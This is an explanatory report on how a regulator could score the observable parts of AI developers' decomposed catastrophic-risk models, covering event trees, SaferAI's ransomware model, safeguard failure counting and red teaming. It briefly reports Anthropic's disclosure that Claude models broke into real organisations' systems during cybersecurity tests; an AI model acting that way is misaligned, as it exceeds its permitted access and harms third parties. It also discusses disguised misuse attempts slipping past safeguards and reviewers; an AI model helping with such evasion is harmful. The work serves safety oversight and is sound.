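# Scoring the observable parts of AI developers' catastrophic risk models

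## What a decomposed risk model is and why its parts would be scored

A decomposed risk model is an estimate of the risk of some disaster, built from a chain or network of smaller estimates: how often an early event happens, how likely that event is to lead to the next one, and how likely the last event is to cause the disaster. Nuclear engineers have long used such models. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, could put their estimates of catastrophic risk in the same form. A regulator could then compare some of the smaller estimates with what happens.

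The parts would be scored because nobody can grade a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe soon enough for the grade to be useful. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026 that included a question about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100; assuming rapid progress, at 1%, 5% and 10%. A regulator would have to wait decades for most of these forecasts to resolve, and would learn little even then, because a forecaster who says 1% and one who says 5% both expect no catastrophe.

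Other questions in the same survey resolve quickly. The median expert expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 to be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and anyone can check that against the FBI's total. But an accurate forecast of cybercrime losses is poor evidence that a forecast of mass death is accurate. A near-term quantity is informative about a distant one only if the two are connected, and a decomposed model is one way to connect them.

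### Frequencies, conditional probabilities and event trees

A shared kitchen is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the students in a large house leave a pan unattended on a hot stove 50 times a year. That figure is a frequency, a count per unit of time, and it can be larger than one. In one case out of ten the food starts to burn. This second figure is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened, and the usual notation is P(burning | unattended) = 0.1. Suppose further that the smoke alarm fails to bring anyone to the kitchen in 4% of the cases where food burns, and that a fire with nobody there to put it out spreads to the rest of the house in 5% of cases. The yearly frequency of a house fire is then

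50 × 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.01,

or one a century.

The multiplication follows from the product rule. The probability that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B | A), and including a third event C multiplies this by P(C | A and B). Starting from a frequency instead of a probability changes only the unit of the answer.

An event tree is a drawing of the same calculation. It begins with the first event and forks at every later step, and the probabilities at each fork add up to one. The kitchen tree starts with 50 pans a year and has four ends: 45 pans do no harm, 4.8 burn and set off a working alarm, 0.19 damage only the kitchen, and 0.01 burn down the house. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how nuclear risk analysts combine event trees with fault trees, which work backwards from an unwanted outcome to its causes.

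Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, which is easy to overlook. The 4% for the alarm is the failure rate in kitchens where those steps have happened, not the share of smoke alarms that stay silent when someone presses the test button. Students who burn their dinner often get tired of the noise and take out the battery, so alarms may fail far more often in kitchens where food burns than in kitchens generally.

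The students also learn about the four figures at very different speeds. Within a year they have 50 unattended pans and about five burnt dinners. They need perhaps a decade to learn anything about the alarm, and could expect two failures in that time. No generation of tenants would live there long enough to learn the last figure from experience.

### The proposal

People make 200 serious attempts a year to misuse a hypothetical AI developer's model, for example to get help with a weapon. The first safeguard lets through 5% of these attempts, the second lets through 10% of those that reach it, and 0.2% of the attempts that get past both end in catastrophe.

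| Quantity | Developer's figure | Cases a year that test it | Events a year left after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse attempts | 200 a year | (a direct count) | 200 |
| First safeguard fails | 0.05 | 200 | 10 |
| Second safeguard fails | 0.10 | 10 | 1 |
| Catastrophe follows | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 |

Each of the three probabilities is a link, the chance of the next step given the previous one. The first two are safeguard failure probabilities. A safeguard's effectiveness is one minus its failure probability, so 0.95 and 0.90 here. The attempts, including those that get past one or both safeguards, are precursors, events short of catastrophe that lie on a path to it and happen often enough to be counted. The third column gives the case count, which is how many times in a period a link's condition is met and the link can be tested. The last figure in the table is the headline estimate,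 the rate of catastrophe implied by the whole model, which is 0.002 a year, or one in 500 years. Suppose also that a regulator has set a limit of 0.0001 a year. The developer's estimate is 20 times that.

Watching for catastrophes would barely help the regulator judge such a headline estimate. If the true annual rate is 0.002, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is about 99.80%; if it is 0.0001, the chance is 99.99%. A regulator who initially thought the two rates equally likely would give the lower one a probability of 50.05% after one catastrophe-free year. Reaching 95% would take about 1,550 such years, during which the model, the safeguards and the attackers would all have to stay the same.

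Under the proposal, the developer submits the whole chain, and the regulator scores it on the parts that resolve. A part resolves when it is decided, by criteria fixed in advance, whether the forecast event happened. The score would come from a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. In the example, the attempt count and the first safeguard are clearly scored quantities, meaning numbers that the regulator compares with outcomes to reward or penalise the developer. The second safeguard is marginal, with ten cases a year. The final link is an unscored quantity, because one case a year is too few to distinguish 0.002 from 0.0001.

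Scoring even some of the parts would help the regulator find errors that it could not find from a bare headline estimate. If 20 attempts get past the first safeguard in a year instead of the forecast ten, the regulator knows within that year that the figure of 0.05 is probably too low, and that replacing it with 0.10 doubles the headline estimate. The chain also shows where people disagree. Two analysts whose totals differ by a factor of 20 may agree on the attempt count and the safeguard figures, and differ only on how often a successful misuse ends in mass death.

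One of the risk management standards that Ziosi and colleagues review already stresses comparing predicted with actual outcomes as part of risk analysis. The proposal adds a reward or penalty to that comparison, which also gives developers a reason to skew their estimates.

The main worry is that a developer could report its warning-event rates honestly, because counting the events would reveal a false figure, but overstate how well its safeguards work where they will rarely or never be tested. The question is whether requiring coherence, meaning that all the submitted numbers must be consistent with each other under the laws of probability, would prevent this.

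### What developers publish and what the rules require

Developers already publish many numbers, but most describe what a model can do. System cards, the documents that accompany new models, report how well a model does on tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, reports a roughly 52-fold speed-up on a task of making training code run faster, against fourfold for a skilled human. Such figures don't estimate the chance that someone will misuse the ability, or that a safeguard will fail to stop them.

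Companies currently decide whether a risk is acceptable by using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has committed to stronger precautions. Checking a model against a threshold gives a yes or no answer, without a probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues also found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and an event tree would have to begin with such a list. Anthropic and OpenAI have released some high-level usage statistics, which could be used to estimate frequencies, but overall disclosure is limited.

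The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, comes closest to calling for a risk estimate as such. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and a developer may express it as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. The Code's own examples include a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros, a matrix entry that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and the single word "moderate", which is enough to meet the Code's requirement on this point.

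A word like "unlikely" can't be scored, because a scoring rule needs a number to compare with the outcome, and "unlikely" is compatible with the event happening or not happening. Words also can't be multiplied to produce a headline estimate. If a developer describes all three links of the example chain as "low", and reasonable readers take "low" to mean anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, then with 200 attempts a year the headline estimate lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.0000002 a year. That is a million-fold range, and the regulator's limit falls inside it. A regulator could fix this by publishing a table that assigns each word a range of probabilities, but the developer would then be submitting coarse numbers. If the table defined "low" as 1% to 10%, a year in which 40 of 200 attempts (20%) got past a safeguard would count against a developer who had rated the chance of that "low".

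There is still a reasonable case for describing risks in words rather than numbers. Ziosi and colleagues report a warning, common in risk management, that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. This is a minor concern for the first safeguard in the example, because 200 cases a year provide enough data to correct an overly precise figure. It is a serious concern for the 0.002 at the end of the chain, because there is no such data to correct it.

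American law does not require a probability either. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use, and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It lets them choose the form of the assessment. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July 2026, would create similar federal duties. Large developers would have to publish their risk thresholds and the results of each assessment, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their precautions are adequate.

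The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. Applying that test requires some estimate of probability, but the bill does not require developers to include one in their framework or transparency report. The bill also forbids developers to make knowingly inaccurate statements in those reports, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that called its risk "low" would be unlikely to be penalized under this rule.

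The incident reports would be of limited use for scoring a chain. The US House of Representatives bill defines a critical safety incident as, among other things, theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. An attempt at misuse that the first safeguard stops is none of these. So a regulator might hear of some failures but never learn how many attempts there were, and estimating a failure probability requires counts of both.

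All this may change before it becomes law. In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). By 1 December she was considering moving ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to start again in the next one.

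### The nearest existing proposal

The closest published proposal moves the forecasting from developers to a set of AI models run by a government or outside agency. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes giving these models, which he calls evaluators, read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier developer. Each evaluator would independently forecast dangerous events over the next one, three, six and twelve months. A high enough probability would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause in development, and the pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

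Abaluck words his sample forecast precisely enough for a betting market. It concerns an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least one million people, anywhere in the world, by 1 June 2029, and to which access to a future OpenAI model contributed substantially. It applies only if OpenAI releases that model before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The forecast would almost certainly resolve "no" whether the evaluator was well informed or badly wrong. He therefore has the evaluators also forecast more frequent events, such as the release dates of new models, test results of unreleased ones and security incidents short of disaster. He would compare their record on these with that of human forecasters before relying on the evaluators. By his own analysis, the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters,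 people with a proven record of accuracy.

In this design, the frequent events mostly test the forecaster's skill. An evaluator that misjudges release dates deserves less trust, but a regulator can't infer from that mistake whether the evaluator's estimate of the risk of a biological catastrophe is too high or too low. In a decomposed model, the tested number is a factor in the headline estimate, so an error in it moves the estimate by a known amount and in a known direction. The two designs partly overlap, since some of Abaluck's intermediate events, such as security incidents, could serve as precursors in a chain.

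An outside evaluator also has different motives from the developer, since it has no product to release and gains nothing by overstating a safeguard. But it depends on what the developer lets it see, and Abaluck expects that some developers might hide information to avoid a shutdown. He proposes audits and heavy penalties, including criminal liability. Dishonesty is then more of a concern in the evidence the developer provides than in the evaluator's risk estimate. If the developer makes the forecast instead, the people who know most about the safeguards write the estimate, but they also have the most to gain from a low one.

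No published work appears to set out the whole scheme, in which the developer submits the full chain and a regulator scores the parts whose outcomes become known. The combination is untested, but its components exist. Event trees come from nuclear safety, scoring rules come from the study of forecasting, and the non-profit SaferAI has helped to build decomposed models of nine kinds of cyber risk from AI.

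## Writing the model so that its parts can be checked

A regulator can score a link only if everyone has agreed beforehand on what counts as a case and what counts as a failure. Most of the work of writing a checkable model therefore goes into definitions. A developer would proceed roughly in this order:

1. Choose the scenarios to model, for example a small group using the AI system to make a weapon.
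2. Split each scenario into the frequency with which it starts, the links that follow, and the harm at the end.
3. Define every event (a "node" of the model) so that a stranger with access to the records could decide whether it happened.
4. Fix the period, the people and places covered, and the source of the data.
5. State each link as a conditional forecast, which counts only if its condition holds.

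SaferAI has published a method that covers the first two steps in detail. It helps less with the other three because SaferAI built its models to estimate risk, not to score whoever made the estimates.

### Choosing scenarios and joining the steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes SaferAI's procedure in six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into quantities, and estimate those quantities for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They then pick indicators of what an AI system can do, usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values at random from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a range for the total risk.

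The choice of scenarios affects the total risk estimate. SaferAI describes a cyberattack by its actor, target and method, and it models nine of the 560 combinations that its initial lists allow. It favours attacks with a historical record and drops implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the models towards familiar attacks, and they don't offer a figure for total cyber risk. A developer that submitted nine scenarios would likewise have estimated only nine risks, but the regulator's limit presumably applies to the total, including risks that nobody modelled.

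Within a scenario, steps combine through what engineers call gates. If an attacker must succeed at every step, the steps meet in an AND gate and their probabilities multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

If success at any one of them is enough, and the attacker can try them all, they meet in an OR gate. The attack then fails only if every route fails:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

Suppose an attacker has a 0.3 chance of tricking an employee out of a password and a 0.6 chance of breaking in through a software flaw. The attacker succeeds with probability 0.18 if both are needed, and 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72 if either is enough. SaferAI also uses a CHOICE gate for cases where trying one route rules out the other, perhaps because it would alert the target. If attackers choose each route half the time, the probability is 0.45. The same two estimates can give results that differ by a factor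 of four depending on how they are combined, and a regulator who checks only the estimates would miss this.

The OR formula assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. SaferAI makes other simplifications of this kind, such as estimating the number of attackers separately from their chance of success, although a higher chance would probably attract more attackers.

### A ransomware model with its numbers

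*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the nine scenarios and publishes one baseline in full. That baseline covers criminal gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized businesses, copy their files, encrypt the originals, and demand a ransom. The figures below are for gangs without useful AI.

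| Quantity | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Breaks in through a known software flaw | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Runs its own code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gains administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Maps the network | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Spreads to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
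| Gathers sensitive files | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Keeps contact with its malware | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Sends the files out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Encrypts the data and disables recovery | 80% | 60% to 90% |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The nine steps form an AND gate, so their percentages multiply, giving 6.4%. The yearly damage is then 10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × about $0.8 million, or $102 million. None of the nine percentages looks extreme, but their uncertainties compound. The share of attacks that succeed would range from 0.1% with every step at the bottom of its range to 43% with every step at the top.

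Only some of these figures could be checked against data. Ransom payments leave traces, and the analysis firm Chainalysis put the worldwide total for 2024 at $813 million. Murray and colleagues compared the cyber model with this figure. In the model, a hundred or so criminals collect roughly $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling that up to all 3,000 criminals gives about $600 million, which is the right order of magnitude. Surveys of companies measure recovery costs. Sources disagree about the share of victims who pay a ransom. Two put it at about 30%, while a third found that 56% had paid and got their data back, possibly because it asked each company about its worst incident.

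The number of attempts is much harder to check, because nobody publishes a count of failed attacks. The cyber paper derives three estimates and settles on 200. The first estimate, 150, is how many attacks ten people could attempt in a year. The second, 350, is the number of known successes divided by an assumed success rate of about 10%. The third, 400, is based on the number of ransoms a gang would need to keep going, using the same 10%. The second and third estimates therefore depend on the success rate, which the model later multiplies by the number of attempts. Records of successful attacks can be used to test the product of the two quantities, about 13 successes per gang per year, but not either one alone. A model with 100 attempts and a 12.8% success rate would fit the records equally well.

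The estimate of 350 attempts a year also depends on what counts as an attacker. The paper defines an affiliate, which rents ransomware from a supplier, as a whole gang. But it uses a record of about three victims per affiliate per year to support a figure of three to four successes per *person*, though some of its other evidence does concern individuals. If the three to four successes belong to a whole gang, the same calculation gives about 35 attempts a year. A definition of "attacker" that an outsider could apply would have settled this before the calculation.

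The individual steps mostly can't be checked against public data. Attackers publish little, victims can report only the attacks they notice, and figures for how often each step succeeds against each type of defence are rare. Murray and colleagues suggest that large companies such as Google and Microsoft, which see many attacks, might notice a change in how often a particular step succeeds. They also want to predict the results of controlled studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI, before anyone runs them.

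The observable parts of the ransomware model are mostly at the end, because victims notice when they lose their files, whereas those of a developer's model of catastrophic misuse are at the beginning.

The cyber models don't include safeguards. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, because determined users could still get around the protections of leading models when the paper appeared. Murray and colleagues note that the models could multiply in the probability of getting such access. In a developer's submission, that probability would be the central part of the model.

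The results with AI are much less certain than the baseline. Nine human experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The team also gave a language model five different professional profiles and used these simulated experts for all nine scenarios. The simulated experts put the most likely number of gangs at 12 with the best AI of October 2025, and at 18 with an AI system that could do every task in the two benchmarks used. Estimated total yearly damage ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion in the first case and from $30 million to $2.9 billion in the second (5th to 95th percentile). The human experts expected far larger increases.

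Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. That effect is an artefact of how the ranges were written down, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### How much detail to include

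A model can be much coarser than this. Wisakanto and colleagues, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), multiply only three factors, in the version that Murray and colleagues quote:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

They also place each likelihood in a broad band instead of giving an exact probability, and combine it with a severity level in a ten-level matrix. This is quick and makes very different risks easy to compare. The drawback for scoring is that the middle factor lumps together almost everything a regulator could observe.

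In the running example, misuse attempts get past both safeguards once a year on average. If these successes are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 63%. Doubling the first safeguard's failure rate would raise it to 86%. With the coarse model, the regulator gets only one yes-or-no result a year, so it would need many years to tell 63% from 86%. The detailed chain provides 200 tests of the first safeguard in a single year.

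A developer also has to decide which precursors to include, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of finding informative ones. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They defined "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, with AI as a proximate cause. The interviews led to 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or did not happen.

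The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to move the final estimate. A question scores low if it asks about an event that would change the estimate greatly but will almost certainly not happen. They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The ratio was eleven for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but that difference was not statistically significant.

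This evidence is modest because there were only eight raters, and they made many of their forecasts very quickly. The score also depends on how much the raters expected to change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether those changes would be justified. Still, a developer could use such interviews to choose precursors before building its chain, although McCaslin and colleagues warn that the process takes a lot of labour.

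A conditional tree also includes the branch where a warning event does not happen, which a simple chain leaves out. Suppose the warning event has a 10% chance of happening, and the risk of catastrophe is 5.5% if it happens and 0.5% if it does not. The total risk is 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%, and nearly half of that comes from catastrophes that occur without the warning event. A chain that runs only through the warning event would give a total of 0.55%.

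### Defining the running example

The interview questions show how specific a definition has to be. One is about AI systems taking power away from people through ordinary administration. It resolves as "yes" if, among other possibilities, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. People who disagree about whether 5% is the right threshold could still agree on whether it was crossed.

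Abaluck's template for conditional forecasts has five components. The table below fills it in for two links of the running example, assuming that the first safeguard is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests and the second is a separate filter that checks answers before the customer sees them. The last row, the data source, is not part of his template.

| Component | First safeguard fails | Catastrophe follows |
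|---|---|---|
| Condition | A conversation asks for help with a weapon on a published list | A dangerous answer gets past both safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | The model writes an answer that outside reviewers rate as real help | An attack with that weapon kills at least 1,000 people |
| Horizon | Conversations in 2027 | Within three years of the answer |
| Scope | All customers, in all countries and products | Deaths anywhere |
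| Causal role of the model | The help is not just a copy of text that the customer supplied | The attack would probably have failed without the answer |
| Data source | A random sample of logs, and all conversations flagged by the developer | A public inquiry by a body named in advance |

The causal row is easy to apply to the first safeguard, because a reviewer can read the conversation. It is very hard to apply to the final link, because after a real attack investigators would have to judge what the attackers could have done without the model, and they might never agree. The horizon also makes this link hard to score. An answer given in December 2027 could contribute to an attack in 2029, so even a year with no catastrophe can't be fully scored until the end of 2030.

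A link whose condition never holds should be void. If no dangerous answer gets past the first safeguard in 2027, the developer gets neither a reward nor a penalty for its figure of 0.10 for the second safeguard. Likewise, if the developer replaces the filter in June, the old forecast covers only the cases up to that date, and the developer has to submit a new one for the rest of the year.

The definitions also show how often each quantity can be observed, and what could spoil the observation.

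| Quantity | Figure | Observed | What the observation depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse attempts | 200 a year | Often | Reviewers recognising an attempt when the customer disguises it |
| First safeguard fails | 0.05 | Often | Logs that include failures the developer did not notice |
| Second safeguard fails | 0.10 | Seldom | About ten cases a year, and an unchanged filter |
| Catastrophe follows | 0.002 | Never, in practice | An event expected once in 500 years |

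The headline estimate of 0.002 a year is valid only if each factor uses the same unit as the one before it. Suppose the 200 attempts are conversations, and 50 people start four each. A developer might count people instead and report 50 attempts, but keep the failure rate of 0.05, which it measured per conversation. The headline estimate would then be 50 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.002 = 0.0005, a quarter of the correct figure. The failure rate per person is higher than 0.05. If the four conversations are independent, the chance that at least one gets past the first safeguard is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19. Both of the developer's numbers would pass an audit separately, so the regulator also has to check that the outcome of each link matches the condition of the next, word for word.

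### Lowering the total through structure

Mismatched units can lower a headline estimate even when every number in the model is accurate, and so, more obviously, can leaving out a path. Suppose that, in addition to the attempts in the chain, someone gets dangerous help once a year from a stolen copy of the model that has no safeguards. If the final link is the same, this path adds 1 × 0.002 and doubles the total to 0.004.

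Risk analysts have a standard remedy called a leak term, a probability p₀ that stands for all the paths nobody modelled. In an OR gate it enters like any other route:

P = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₘ)

SaferAI sets the term for unmodelled paths to zero. Murray and colleagues say they do this for simplicity and do not claim to have covered every path, which is reasonable in an early research model. But in a submission that a regulator compares with a limit, setting the term to zero amounts to claiming that no other path exists. Unmodelled paths that added 0.0001 a year would by themselves reach the invented limit of 0.0001 a year.

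The regulator can learn something about the leak from the events it observes. If outside reviewers find ten dangerous answers that reached customers over several years, and two came by a route missing from the model, the modelled paths cover roughly 80% of such events. Dividing the frequency of the modelled paths by 0.8 would be a crude correction but better than none, though it would still miss any route that nobody notices.

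Over-splitting works in the opposite way, by adding steps. A developer might split the final link, which nobody can test, into four stages: obtaining materials, making the weapon, delivering it, and causing mass deaths. If each stage gets a probability of 0.2, which doesn't seem especially optimistic, the product is 0.0016, close to the original 0.002. If the developer then adds two more stages, recruiting helpers and avoiding the police, and gives each of them 0.2 as well, the product drops to 0.000064 and the headline estimate falls below the regulator's limit.

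Splitting a link into stages should not change its probability. If 0.002 was right before the split, the conditional probabilities of the stages must still multiply to 0.002, regardless of the number of stages. The six-stage version wrongly uses 0.2 as the chance of avoiding the police. That is plausible for an average criminal, but this stage applies only to people who have already made and moved a weapon. They are probably skilled, careful and well funded, so their chance is much higher. The same kind of dependence affects safeguards, since an attacker who can beat the first is often better than average at beating the second.

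SaferAI has several rules against splitting an attack into too many steps, and a regulator could use them to audit a submission. Murray and colleagues avoid steps that an attack can do without and steps whose chance of failure is already counted in another step. In the ransomware model, they leave out keeping long-term access to the network, because a fast gang doesn't need it, and evading defences, because the other steps already allow for detection. Including both, each with a 0.7 probability of success, would have reduced the attack's estimated success rate from 6.4% to 3.1%.

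Splitting a step can also reveal routes that people overlook when they estimate it as a whole. For example, someone estimating the chance that a user gets dangerous help may think only of clever wording, and remember stolen accounts, older versions of the model, and employees only when asked to list every route. Each alternative route enters through an OR gate, so adding one can only raise the total if everything else stays the same, whereas adding a required step can only lower it. A regulator should therefore look hardest at long AND gates and at steps with only one route, and doesn't need to be suspicious of detail in general.

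Murray and colleagues argue that when a risk model is split into parts, the narrower quantities are easier to estimate and show which mechanisms drive the risk. But they also argue that an explicit list of routes will miss some that an expert would have allowed for in an overall judgement, and that experts may imagine a different attack at each step, so that the product of their estimates doesn't describe any attack that could really happen. Detail also makes more work for the human experts, each of whom had to make 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware model alone.

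These are arguments rather than experimental results, but there is some older evidence about missing branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how likely each one was. For some people, the diagram left out several major causes. They should have moved all the probability of the missing causes to the branch for "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. If regulators are similar, they will tend to accept the listed paths as nearly complete.

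SaferAI ran a small test of whether a reviewer would notice wrong numbers. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer, so it proves little, and it did not check whether he would notice a missing step or route.

A regulator could guard against both problems by requiring two estimates of each important link, one made for the link as a whole and one built up from its stages. The people who make the overall estimate should not see the stages first. If they put the final link at 0.002 and the estimates for its six stages multiply to 0.000064, at least one of the two results is wrong by a large factor. The developer would then have to explain the difference before using the lower number.

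## Measuring how well safeguards work

A developer can estimate the number of misuse attempts from its logs, with some error. To estimate the probability that a safeguard fails, it also needs to count the attempts that got past the safeguard. The developer's own systems missed these attempts, so unlike blocked ones, which leave a record, they look like ordinary traffic until a second system or a person notices them.

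### Failures missing from the count

Suppose 180 of the 200 attempts in the running example are clumsy, 20 are well disguised, and the first safeguard is worse than the developer believes. It lets through 4 of the clumsy attempts and 16 of the disguised ones. Reviewers who read the logs afterwards recognise every clumsy attempt but only a quarter of the disguised ones.

| | Attempts | Got through | Failure probability |
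|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 180 | 4 | 2.2% |
| Disguised | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| All attempts | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| What the reviewers find | 185 | 8 | 4.3% |

The developer would honestly report a failure probability of about 4% when the true probability is 10%. A regulator who scored that forecast against the reviewers' count would reward it for accuracy. The gap arises because a disguise that fools the safeguard can also fool the reviewers.

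Missing an attempt that the safeguard stopped does less harm than missing one that got through. It makes the attempt count too low and the failure probability too high by the same factor, so the errors cancel when the two are multiplied to get the headline estimate. Missed failures do lower the estimate, here by a factor of 2.5 (8 failures instead of 20). Even for stopped attempts, the errors don't cancel if the developer takes the two numbers from different sources, such as the attempt count from its logs and the failure probability from a laboratory test.

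A developer can also overlook failures by leaving relevant records out of its search. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). In September, it reported a fourth case, which dated from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and staff found them only while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The corrected total is four incidents or seven runs, because one incident consisted of four separate runs against the same target.

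### What each kind of evidence measures

Developers and regulators can look for safeguard failures in several ways. Some reveal more than others about determined attackers, who study a safeguard and change their approach until something works.

| Evidence | What it measures | How far it applies to attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Live incident records | Failures that someone noticed | Includes real attackers, but tends to omit the most skilled |
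| Re-examination of past traffic | Some of the failures that nobody noticed at the time | Further than live records, but misses disguises the reviewers don't know |
| Planted test cases | The share of a known number of attempts that gets through | Not far, because the cases are fixed in advance |
| Outside testing | The time and skill needed to get through | Furthest, if testers have at least the attackers' time and money |
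| Bug bounties | Whether anyone will report a way through for the price offered | Partly, because some people would rather use or sell what they find |

Re-examination is difficult when failures are rare. If the 200 attempts are spread among a billion conversations, a random sample of a million will contain 0.2 of them on average. A developer therefore has to narrow the search first. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic ran an automatic scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence about incidents that leave such signs, but Claude did not review the other 98% of the transcripts, and Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it widened the search.

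Comparing two separate reviews of the same traffic can give an estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose one review finds 8 failures, the other finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second review found half of the first review's failures, so it probably found about half of all failures. That puts the total at around 20, about 6 of which both reviews missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method assumes that the reviews find failures independently. If both look for the same warning signs, they will mostly find the same failures. With 7 on both lists, the estimated total would drop to about 11, even if the true total were still 20.

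Planting test cases avoids the problem of the unknown total. An outside body could slip 400 harmful-looking requests into a developer's live traffic without telling the monitoring team which they are. If 20 get past the safeguard and the team later notices 8 of them, the failure probability for these cases is 5% and the team catches 40% of the failures. The 40% may be the more useful result, because it can be used to correct the count of real failures. If the team has also noticed 8 real failures, the true number is about 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20.

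The correction works only if the planted failures are as hard to notice as real ones. They are probably easier to notice, because the people who write them have less reason to be ingenious than someone who wants a weapon, and in that case the real number is higher than 20. A developer could also train its safeguard on the planted requests and pass the next test without stopping any more real attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard against this for red teaming, in which a developer hires people to attack its own system. The paper's hypothetical developer may learn from the red team's successes only through the routine process that patches weaknesses for everyone.

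Unlike a planted request, a red team can change tactics. This matters because attackers can try repeatedly, and a 5% chance of success per try gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries. Real tries aren't independent, since attackers learn from their mistakes, and a developer may ban them before the fiftieth. But repeated tries are one reason testers often record how long it takes to break a safeguard instead of the share of requests it stops.

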